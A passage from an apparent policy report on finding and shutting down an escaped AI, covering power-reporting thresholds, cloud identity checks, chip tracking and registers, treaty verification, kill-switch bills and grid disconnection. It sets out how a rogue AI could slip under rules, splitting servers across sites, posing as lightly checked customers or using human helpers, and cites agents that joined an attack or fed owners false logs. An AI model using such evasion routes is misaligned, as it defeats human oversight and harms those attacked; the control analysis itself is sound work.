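The figures also arrive too late to catch anything that grows quickly. Operators report each calendar year's figures by the following May, so a site that opened in January 2026 need not appear until May 2027. In those 16 months, an AI that doubled its servers every month would go from one server to about 65,000. Investigators could still use the database to see which large loads belong to known data centers.

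Federal statistics in the United States are faster but less detailed. The Energy Information Administration publishes monthly electricity figures with a delay of about two months, but it groups most data centers with shops and offices as commercial customers. In early 2024 it began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners. The industry sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. A survey meant to find hidden AI computing would probably meet similar resistance, and the people hiding it would not respond.

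Rules for large grid loads start much higher. A Texas law from 2025 sets extra duties for new loads of 75 MW or more, and in October of that year the US energy secretary asked federal regulators to write connection rules for loads above 20 MW. The thousand B300 servers that an AI needs to act at scale would draw 15 to 20 MW, so they could fit just under the lower threshold even if they were all in one building. The Texas audit of 2026 would be more useful to an investigator because it collects information on who owns and finances each project. But it covers projects waiting for a connection, not tenants who move into a building that already has one.

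Only the data that utilities collect for themselves are timely. Smart meters can show a new 300-kilowatt load on the day it starts, but a utility would need a reason to look for such loads and somebody to report them to, and no existing duty provides either.

### Customer checks

A cloud provider is in a better position than a utility, because it knows which machines each customer rents and can ask who the customer is, which customer checks would require it to do. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement that they report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed rules for both in January 2024 but had not finalized them when Trump, back in office, revoked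 the 2023 order in January 2025. The 2021 order remained in place.

The proposed identity check would have applied to rentals of any size, including a foreigner renting a single server. The provider would have kept the identity records and described its procedures to the government. Americans would only have had to show that they were not foreign. An escaped AI would presumably have posed as whichever kind of customer faced the fewest checks.

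In 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, decided that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country.

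That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if the sender knows the center will supply a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including their indirect owners. Data centers already serving such companies on that scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a license if they want to continue.

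The rule also requires a data center that bought its chips for a permitted purpose to get a license if it later starts supplying one of these companies above the threshold. Separately, the rule requires licenses for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with American parents are exempt from that requirement if they meet reporting conditions.

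According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a "large amount" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, which draw 1.1 to 1.3 MW with cooling. About 42 B300 servers provide the same number of H100-equivalents and could run 2,700 agents.

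This rule would rarely apply to an escaped AI. The AI could spend about $55,000 a day on B300 servers before reaching the threshold, which applies only if the customer appears to belong to a company from one of the listed countries. The rule might incidentally help a little, since a provider that has to trace a customer's owners may discover that the customer is a company with no real owners. BIS would see the license applications, but providers would keep most of the information.

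The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. This would be worth copying, but a rule aimed at escaped AIs would need to add up computing power across providers, which is much harder because no provider knows what a customer rents from its competitors.

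The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. The main problem for a provider that suspects its customer is an AI is that reporting a paying customer costs money, and a voluntary channel does not solve this.

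A check meant to catch escaped AIs would have to cover domestic customers and start at a single eight-chip server. It might require a live conversation with a responsible person and some evidence of where the money comes from. This would inconvenience small companies and universities, but it would not be an absurd requirement for a customer about to spend $1,300 a day. An AI could pass the check if a human helper answered the questions, but the police would then have the name of a person to question if they later traced an attack to the server.

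### Checking where chips are

Location verification is the proposal that has come closest to becoming law for chips. The usual method measures delay. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometers between the landmark and the chip:

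distance in kilometers ≤ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a landmark in Frankfurt within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometers of Frankfurt, so it cannot be in China. A slow answer proves much less, because congested networks and indirect cables add delay and make a chip look farther away than it is. The method is therefore good at confirming that a chip is near where its owner says, but a failed check is only a reason to investigate. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the main security problem.

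CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares this method with alternatives such as video inspections and inventory software. It recommends a central system of electronic checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Such a system would help enforce export controls, mainly by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". CSET also thinks the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

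CSET suggests that an independent organization certified by BIS run the landmark servers and see the data, so that chip companies don't have to police their own customers. A single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after it has changed owners several times.

Location verification works on individual chips, so in principle it could reach even the smallest rogue operation that uses the right kind of chip. But it only shows where a chip is, and does not identify who is using it. If an escaped AI rents a server in Virginia, the chips are still where their owner says they are. The same is true if a front company buys 570 chips for a 1 MW site and installs them at the address on the order. Location checks would matter mainly for an AI whose helpers bought smuggled or stolen chips, or moved chips after the sale.

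### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require such checks. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require that exported AI chips carry a mechanism showing whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden country. The department could choose the mechanism. The options are electronic location checks, inspections of the facility, and statements by the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

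These options vary widely in strength. A dishonest company can easily sign a false statement. Rehman, who has no legal training and is relying on a reading of the bill, objects that the inspections would only be "periodic". If inspectors come on a predictable date, they may see only what the owner has prepared for them, so nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice.

The bill covers chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is inside the country, so the bill would not cover most of the chips that an escaped AI might use. Leaving them out makes sense in a law against smuggling to China, but would be strange in a law against escaped AIs.

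As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law, but its chances looked good. In July, lawmakers moved to put three measures on chip exports into the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last the sponsors needed. Congress has also passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The final text could still change what the mechanism has to do.

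Industry has raised two main objections. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer reporters' questions about his account. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a purely software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. One million dollars would rent one B300 server for about two years. CSET is less optimistic about the cost, presumably because it includes the inspections and administration around the software.

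The other objection is that tracking would put a back door into every chip. Nvidia has said that it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring any mechanism that limits what a chip can do, such as a kill switch. It adds that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are, and that inspections could replace electronic checks at sites with no internet connection. This is a good reply to the fear of back doors, but without a kill switch, a chip that failed its check would keep running, so somebody would have to go and find it.

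### Registers of chips

A location check is much more useful if the authorities know where a chip should be and who owns it. A register would record every advanced chip's serial number, owner, declared location and changes of ownership. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central register. In 2025 CNAS proposed a step in that direction, a requirement to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip leaves the country or changes owner abroad. CSET's idea of a single body that knows each chip's intended location also amounts to a register.

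A register would cover buyers that the other measures miss. The front company with 570 chips would appear in it as a new owner with no history, and an investigator could compare that entry with the company's tax records, staff and customers. The register would help little with renters, because a rented chip stays registered to its owner. To cover renters, it would have to record who uses each chip, and big cloud providers move chips between customers all day.

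A chip register would also start with a gap, because owners would have to register existing chips after the fact. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in March 2026. If the total keeps doubling every nine months, chips sold before the register began would make up only about a sixth of the world's computing power after two years. That would help a government that wants to limit large training runs, but the older chips would still provide about a thousand times more computing power than an escaped AI looking for a thousand servers needs.

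Small errors matter for the same reason. If a register accounted for 99.9 percent of the March 2026 stock, the missing 0.1 percent would be 20,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more computing power than a thousand B300 servers. Early records would be far less complete. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled to China is more than 30 times that amount. A register could therefore rule out a secret frontier-scale training site long before it could rule out a few thousand rogue agents.

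### Why some researchers would track chips before data centers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, favors having a treaty's inspectors put most of their effort into tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centers. It gives four reasons.

Training methods are getting better at spreading work across many data centers, so a violator may not need a large site. Secret data centers may also be hard to find. Chips are closer than buildings to what a treaty would regulate, since a pallet of AI chips is almost certainly for AI, while a large building with a substation might be a data center for video streaming. Only a handful of factories make the chips, and inspectors can watch those much more easily than every industrial building in the world.

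The evidence on power draws supports tracking chips, especially for small sites. Nobody can reliably identify a 1 MW data center in satellite images, but its 570 chips all came from the same few factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends monitoring data centers. Each method can be used to check the other. If a customs record shows 50,000 chips going to a country and satellite images show no building that could power them, one of the two sources must be wrong or incomplete.

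The simplest form of tracking needs little technology. Inspectors visit each declared data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could start immediately if they agreed to let the inspectors in. Checks built into the chips would make many visits unnecessary, but they need better protection against tampering.

Scher and Thiergart had in mind governments that secretly break a treaty, with intelligence services and national budgets behind them. An escaped AI would usually have fewer resources, so a system that could catch a state should also catch an AI attempting the same thing. But an escaped AI might only be trying to keep running, which takes one server rather than the thousands of undeclared chips a state would need to break a treaty on training. That server could belong to someone whose declarations are entirely truthful.

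### What treaty verification would measure

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out how the chips are being used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one approach that resembles an audit. A data center keeps a record of its jobs, inspectors rerun parts of a sample of them on computers that both sides trust, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This applies the bookkeeping test to a whole country and has the same weakness with small jobs.

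Another approach limits the connections between groups of chips. Inspectors might allow 128 chips to exchange data at full speed among themselves but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection can easily carry the text needed to serve users, but it is too slow for the corrections that chips exchange during training, so the group cannot efficiently join a large training run. This looks promising as protection against an AI that wants to train a successor. It would not stop an AI from running on the 128 chips, which could hold several copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.

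Scher and Thiergart recognize that overseeing inference is harder than overseeing training, because inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model. They see promise in using strong security to keep the weights inside one data center and then watching that center closely. This protection works only before an AI escapes, since escaping means that the weights have gotten out.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the July 2025 study that recommended combining satellite images with inspections, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One is security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips: taps that record network traffic, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power draw. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Any one layer might fail, but a violator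 would have to defeat all six to avoid detection.

The power sensors would work much like the probe in the H200 experiment, so inspectors would have to find the chips first. The study also covers only AI development and deployment on thousands of high-end chips, many more than an escaped AI needs at first.

The layers that rely on people apply to an escaped AI better than one might expect. If a hotline existed, the landlord or electrician of a 1 MW site could call it, provided they had some idea that they were working for an AI.

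The draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, sets a much lower threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would put every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents under international monitoring. It would also ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, one five-hundredth of the number used to train Grok 4. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach 10^24, so a cluster too small to be monitored could not exceed the training limit quickly.

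Sixteen H100s, MIRI's threshold for monitoring, draw 22 to 28 kilowatts with cooling. A server with eight B300s counts as about 18 H100-equivalents, so it would need monitoring. MIRI chose the threshold to stop companies and states from training dangerous models, but it happens to be just below what one copy of an AI like Kimi K3 needs. A small model that runs on one or two H100s would fall below the threshold.

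### The thresholds beside an escaped AI's needs

Thresholds in kilowatts are easier to compare with the power needs of an escaped AI. The table assumes that each B300 server draws 15 to 20 kilowatts, including cooling, and runs 64 agents. It counts every working agent as a copy of the AI.

| Power with cooling | What an escaped AI could run | Rule or proposal that starts about here |
|---|---|---|
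| 15 to 20 kW | One server, enough for one copy to survive | MIRI's draft treaty (16 H100-equivalents) |
| 50 kW | 3 servers, about 190 copies | Quebec's cryptocurrency tariff |
| 240 to 320 kW | 16 servers, 1,000 copies | None |
| 600 to 750 kW | 35 servers, about 2,200 copies | EU energy reporting (500 kW of IT power) |
| 600 to 850 kW | 42 servers, about 2,700 copies | US remote-access rule (12,000,000 units) |
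| 15 to 20 MW | 1,000 servers, 64,000 copies | Connection rules requested by the US energy secretary (above 20 MW) |
| 75 MW | 3,750 to 5,000 servers | Texas rules for large loads |
| 140 MW | A training run the size of Grok 4's in two months | Above every threshold in the table |

If each of the 1,000 copies had a server to itself, they would need 15 to 20 MW instead of about 300 kilowatts.

Among the rules in force, only Quebec's has a threshold low enough to cover 1,000 copies sharing servers at one site, and it applies to cryptocurrency. By the time an AI reached the EU or US thresholds, it could be running more agents than took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A training run the size of Grok 4's would exceed every threshold if it happened in one place, but an AI could avoid the rules that apply to single sites by spreading its machines across several. To keep each site below the EU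 threshold, it would need to split a thousand servers among about 35 sites, each with 400 kilowatts of IT power.

MIRI's treaty would make an unmonitored 25-kilowatt cluster illegal, but satellites miss most sites below 10 megawatts. Governments would have to find these clusters through sales records, informants or inspections, or rely on owners to declare them. Most owners probably would, since they have little to gain from breaking the law, and each declared cluster would leave fewer places to search.

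### Privacy, power and falling hardware needs

Lower thresholds would affect many more people. A rule that starts at 20 MW would cover a few hundred companies, most of which already have lawyers who handle regulation, while one that starts at a single server would also cover university departments, hospitals and startups. Records kept at that level could reveal trade secrets or what each research group is working on. Location checks are less intrusive, since they can show a chip's general area without showing what it computes. A register of owners reveals more, and a record of every renter and workload would be close to surveillance of a whole industry.

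The usual response to privacy concerns is to collect less data and store it separately. A cloud provider could hold identity records and release them only under a court order, while an independent body held the locations of chips. This would protect privacy but slow down an investigation that needed both, and the delay might help a fast-growing AI. A complete register would also be an attractive target for an escaped AI, since it would show where the world's chips are and who owns them.

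A government that decides who gets chips or a grid connection can also use that control to favor its friends, punish critics and protect established companies from new ones. The 2025 study of six layers warns that verification needs guardrails against abuse and the concentration of power, and the 2026 energy proposal acknowledges that regulators could misuse its conditions for censorship or protectionism. Supporters answer that a lack of oversight also concentrates power in the few companies that own most of the chips. That is true, but regulators would still need careful limits.

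Falling hardware needs are a harder problem because better administration can't solve them. By Epoch AI's figures, each H100-equivalent could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before. If that continued for three years, the number of agents that fit under the US remote-access threshold would rise from 2,700 to almost 16,000 with no change in the rule. Models that fit on a gaming card would be outside every measure described here, including MIRI's.

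Governments could lower the thresholds every year, but each cut would bring in more harmless owners. To deal with the cause, MIRI's draft would also restrict research that makes AI more efficient. This would keep the limit of 16 chips meaningful for longer, but it would also forbid a good deal of ordinary computer science. It would be difficult to enforce too, because research on algorithms needs far less equipment than training does and its results can be sent by email.

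Thresholds for tracking chips and power use could be useful even if they don't catch every escaped AI. They could ensure that the largest concentrations of chips have known operators. An AI trying to train a successor would then have to use inspected sites or spread the work across many small ones at a much higher cost. That would hold for as long as frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips. Thresholds would not help with an AI that can do its damage from one server. In that case, the most useful record may be contact details for whoever can turn the server off.

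## Cutting off power, networks or access

Premise 5 is that once people have found an escaped AI, they can cut it off. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that in the United States, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI's power quickly. They order the possible responses from monitoring the AI to disconnecting its data center from the grid, which comes last because it is the least precise and costs the most.

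The table below uses a similar series of escalating steps but extends it to a shutdown of the internet. The times are rough and are measured from the decision to act.

| Option | Who can do it | How long it takes | What else it breaks | Copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a run | Whoever operates the AI | Seconds to minutes | Little | Unaffected |
| Suspending an account | The cloud provider | Minutes | The customer's other work | Unaffected, unless they use the same account |
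| Disconnecting one data center | Its operator, willingly or under a court order | Minutes to hours if willing, probably days through a court | Every other service at the site | Unaffected |
| Blacking out a region | Utilities and grid operators, though not clearly for this purpose | Minutes to hours, and perhaps days to restore power | Homes, hospitals, water, phones | Unaffected outside the region |
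| Shutting down much of the internet | No single authority | Hours to days, if it is possible at all | Payments, public safety, industrial controls | Still running, but less able to spread and coordinate |

### Ending a run or suspending an account

Ending a run on one server takes a single command. A large AI service runs on many servers, often with software that automatically replaces any copy that stops, so its operator has to find and stop every copy. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." After the July incident, OpenAI began working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI monitor that watches agents' chains of thought. Most of the delay in July came from people who saw warnings and didn't act on them, so automation could help a lot. A false alarm would usually only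 interrupt some work.

If an escaped AI is running on a cloud provider's machines, its developer can't shut it down, but the provider can by suspending the customer's account. The provider's terms of service normally allow this. If the AI has hijacked an ordinary company's account, the suspension also takes down that company's website and databases. Suspension may not stop the AI, because it may hold other accounts and passwords that nobody knows about.

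Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which these simple measures all fail. A medium-sized firm licenses a developer's closed model, trains it further for cybersecurity work and runs it on rented space in a shared data center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new logins for itself under the firm's account and gives the firm false logs, so the firm notices nothing for weeks. The developer has no control over the modified agent. Someone would then have to shut down the data center, and its operator might refuse or be impossible to reach.

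### What disconnecting a data center involves

Electricity reaches a large data center through a substation, then passes through circuit breakers, transformers and batteries on its way to the servers. The utility can cut off the grid supply within seconds by opening the breakers on its side, but the servers keep running because the batteries take over immediately. The batteries typically last a few minutes, which gives the diesel generators time to start. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

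At full load, the 140 MW example site would burn about 37,000 liters of diesel an hour, roughly one tanker truck's load. Many data centers store enough fuel for a day or two. If the authorities stopped deliveries, the site would lose power when its stored fuel ran out, but the AI would have until then to copy itself elsewhere.

A site with its own power plant could run for much longer. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines power the data center's expansion. Opening the utility's breakers would not stop a site that runs entirely on such turbines, so somebody would have to shut them down or close the gas supply.

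The quickest way to turn off the servers is to open the breakers between them and the batteries. Many computer rooms have an emergency button that does this. The operator's staff could cut the power in minutes, but police acting without them would need an electrician who understood the site. A sudden loss of power can destroy other customers' unsaved data.

Cutting the power leaves the weights on the disks, so the AI may start running again if the servers boot normally when the power returns. Responders would have to remove or erase the disks before allowing a normal restart, and would probably want to keep one copy as evidence.

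A government could also leave the power on and disconnect the site from the internet. The AI would keep running but could no longer attack anyone outside or send out more copies of itself. This is easy if the operator cooperates. Otherwise, as Colgan and colleagues explain, the government would have to compel many private network companies to act, under legal powers that are untested or ill-suited to the task. The AI could still use any connection the government missed.

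Other people may depend on the same site, including the government that wants to close it. In June 2026, the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit over the gas turbines at one of xAI's data centers. The Defense Department called the site critical to national security and revealed that it had used xAI's Grok model to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). The blog post *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes that regulators require AI providers to keep weaker, safer models ready to take over. This would make officials less reluctant to shut down a dangerous model, but if they closed the whole data center, the replacement would have to run elsewhere.

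### Texas Senate Bill 6 and federal grid orders

Texas has detailed rules for disconnecting large electricity users, but they are meant to prevent blackouts. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, in force since June 2025, covers most new customers that connect directly to the high-voltage grid after 31 December 2025. Before connecting such a customer, the utility must install the equipment needed to cut the customer's load when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders emergency power cuts.

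Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may also have the utility require some large customers to either start their backup generators or reduce their load. This applies to loads above 75 MW with enough backup generation to cover at least half their demand. A data center can comply by starting its generators, which lets it keep every chip running. The law also creates a service in which large customers volunteer to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

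A stricter rule applies to new large loads that share a grid connection with an existing power plant. In July 2026, the Texas utility commission decided the first such contested case, over a planned 260 MW AI data center beside a wind farm. The site must be able to disconnect completely from the grid within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction. According to the law firm White & Case's guide *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, the developer Crusoe objected that shutting down so fast could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that Crusoe had accepted in return for a quicker connection.

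Thirty minutes would be fast enough to matter in an AI emergency, but the order only covers power from the grid. The wider site will also have 933 MW of gas turbines that are not connected to the grid, so ERCOT cannot cut off the power they supply.

The Texas Public Utility Commission approved "ride-through" rules for data centers in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*) and adopted general connection standards for large loads on 18 September (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Ride-through rules require large users to stay connected through brief disturbances, because the grid can become unstable if many drop off at once. Suddenly disconnecting several large data centers to stop an AI would carry the same risk.

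Federal emergency orders have also moved data centers onto backup power. During a heat wave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their generators (Hale, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026). An October order allowed large users to be directed to backup power if necessary (Combs, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, 2026). These orders free up electricity for other people while the computers keep running.

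The government might have trouble using the Energy Department's emergency power for anything other than a shortage of electricity. A federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that the department could not use it to keep a Michigan coal plant open when there was no real emergency. The court called the power "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to Owen Frazier's *Court kills Trump's emergency coal order* (2026). An escaped AI would be an emergency, but not an electricity shortage. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is a court order against the data center, and that disconnecting it from the grid is a weak backstop.

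### Bills for an AI emergency

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a US shutdown power specifically for AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring companies to remain able to shut down their AI systems. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, Homeland Security could order a company to slow down its system or switch it off. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

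Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) explains that the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Incidents during structured testing do not count, so the bill might not have covered the July attack, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who is due to join the House Democratic leadership in January, hoped to pass it before the session ended.

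The bill would help most against a rogue deployment inside an AI company, where the developer's off switch works. After a full escape, the escaped copy would keep running even if the developer fully obeyed the order. A 15-day reporting period is also long compared with the hour or less that copying can take.

In Britain, *Alex Sobel's amendment* would instead give ministers "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of the data centres where AI runs, or of AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. Sobel, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons in June that the UK had no such power (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). Around that time, the government had not endorsed the amendment and the Commons had not considered it, according to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the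 problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones has also proposed such powers in the House of Lords.

This approach suits an escaped AI better, because an order could reach the host even if the developer had lost control, though it would not apply in other countries. Colgan and colleagues also criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI rather than how to carry out that decision. An order to a data center is much more useful if someone already knows which breakers to open and how to reach the night staff.

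### Blacking out a region

If the authorities knew only roughly where the AI was, they could cut power to the whole area. Utilities already do this in small blocks during shortages, but they usually spare hospitals and rotate the cuts so that nobody is without power for long. A blackout meant to stop an AI would have to cover everyone and last until people had searched the area.

A regional blackout would cut power to homes and shops immediately, but large data centers would be among the last buildings to lose it. It would therefore work better against servers in offices and garages, which seldom have generators. It would also hinder the search for the AI, because mobile phone towers and traffic lights have limited backup power. Copies outside the region would keep running, and those inside could restart when the power returned.

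### Three extreme options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organization RAND, examines what the United States could do quickly and alone against a catastrophic AI that has already spread around the world. It covers three options: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and specialized AI that fights the rogue one.

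A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy attached electronics. At its maximum strength of about 50,000 volts per meter, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter wire. But a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and data centers are often built of heavy materials. Only a real explosion could show how many servers would fail.

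Each explosion also produces more than 75 percent of the maximum field over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 warheads. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The pulses would probably severely damage the power grids people would need to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option is probably not viable and prefers cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a region when the targets are known.

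The aim of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. One way is to interrupt routing, the system by which networks tell each other where to send data. This would require control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, many of which are outside the United States. Another is to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States, so Vermeer considers this more feasible. Most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

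Physically disconnecting the internet would be even harder. The world has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Closing the busiest ones would disrupt most traffic but not stop all of it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from every machine without using the internet to coordinate.

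The specialized AI could take two forms. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines the rogue AI was using and waste the computing power it needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work but still highly speculative. They would need the same ability to break into computers that makes the rogue AI dangerous, and a tool restricted enough to be safe might lose to the rogue AI.

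Vermeer concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable, so governments should plan together in advance and prioritize prevention. That seems right for the severe case in the paper, where an AI threatens humanity and can survive without human maintenance. Because the paper assumes such an AI and deliberately leaves out local measures, it shows little about the chance of removing an AI that has only a few dozen servers.

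### Choosing a response without knowing who attacked

RAND also tested how officials might decide what to shut down. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Fifty people took part in all, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council who had to advise the president.

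In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

The players struggled to choose a response because the best options for the different possible attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. Preparing for war with China would make getting that help very difficult.

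They also lacked the means to find out. Much of the evidence was on private companies' networks, and most of the experts who could analyze an AI model worked for AI companies. This part of the exercise was realistic, since in July 2026 Hugging Face at first mistook OpenAI's agents for an ordinary intruder.

The players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. But they thought the government was poor at shutting down specific systems, had no good list of what to unplug first, and did not know what else would stop working. Some thought an effective response to the AI in the second half might be nearly impossible. The designers had decided in advance how far it had spread, so this opinion is not evidence that a real AI would get that far. The lack of a plan for the first week is a more useful finding, because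 it would matter in a much smaller incident too.

### One 100 MW site and 10,000 small servers

A data center with 100 MW of IT power uses as much electricity as 10,000 servers of 10 kW each, but switching off the data center is very different from switching off the 10,000 servers.

| | One 100 MW site | 10,000 servers of 10 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | One operator | Anywhere from a few cloud companies to 10,000 owners |
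| Legal orders needed if they refuse | One, in one country | Possibly thousands, in many countries |
| Backup power | Batteries, generators and perhaps gas turbines | Depends on the building; often little outside data centers |
| Left running if 1 percent of attempts fail | All or nothing | 100 servers |

At the single site, the operator can stop everything with one decision, though the government may have to go to court to force it. It is hard to stop all of the scattered servers, even though any one of them is easy to stop. If 100 survived and their number doubled every month, there would be 10,000 again in less than seven months.

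A blackout would be far too indiscriminate a way to deal with them. Even if all 10,000 were in New York State, they would use about 0.3 percent of the state's peak demand, so blacking out the state would cut off roughly 300 times as much electricity as the AI was using.

The number of people who have to act matters more than the number of machines. If the AI rented all 10,000 servers from five cloud companies, those companies could stop it in an afternoon if they cooperated and could recognize its accounts. If 10,000 small businesses owned the servers, somebody would have to find and persuade each one, or find a flaw in the AI's software that allowed a single operation to shut it down everywhere. An operation like the one against Sality would not be enough, because that one only cut the infected computers off from one another and from their operator, and each copy of an AI could keep working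 alone.

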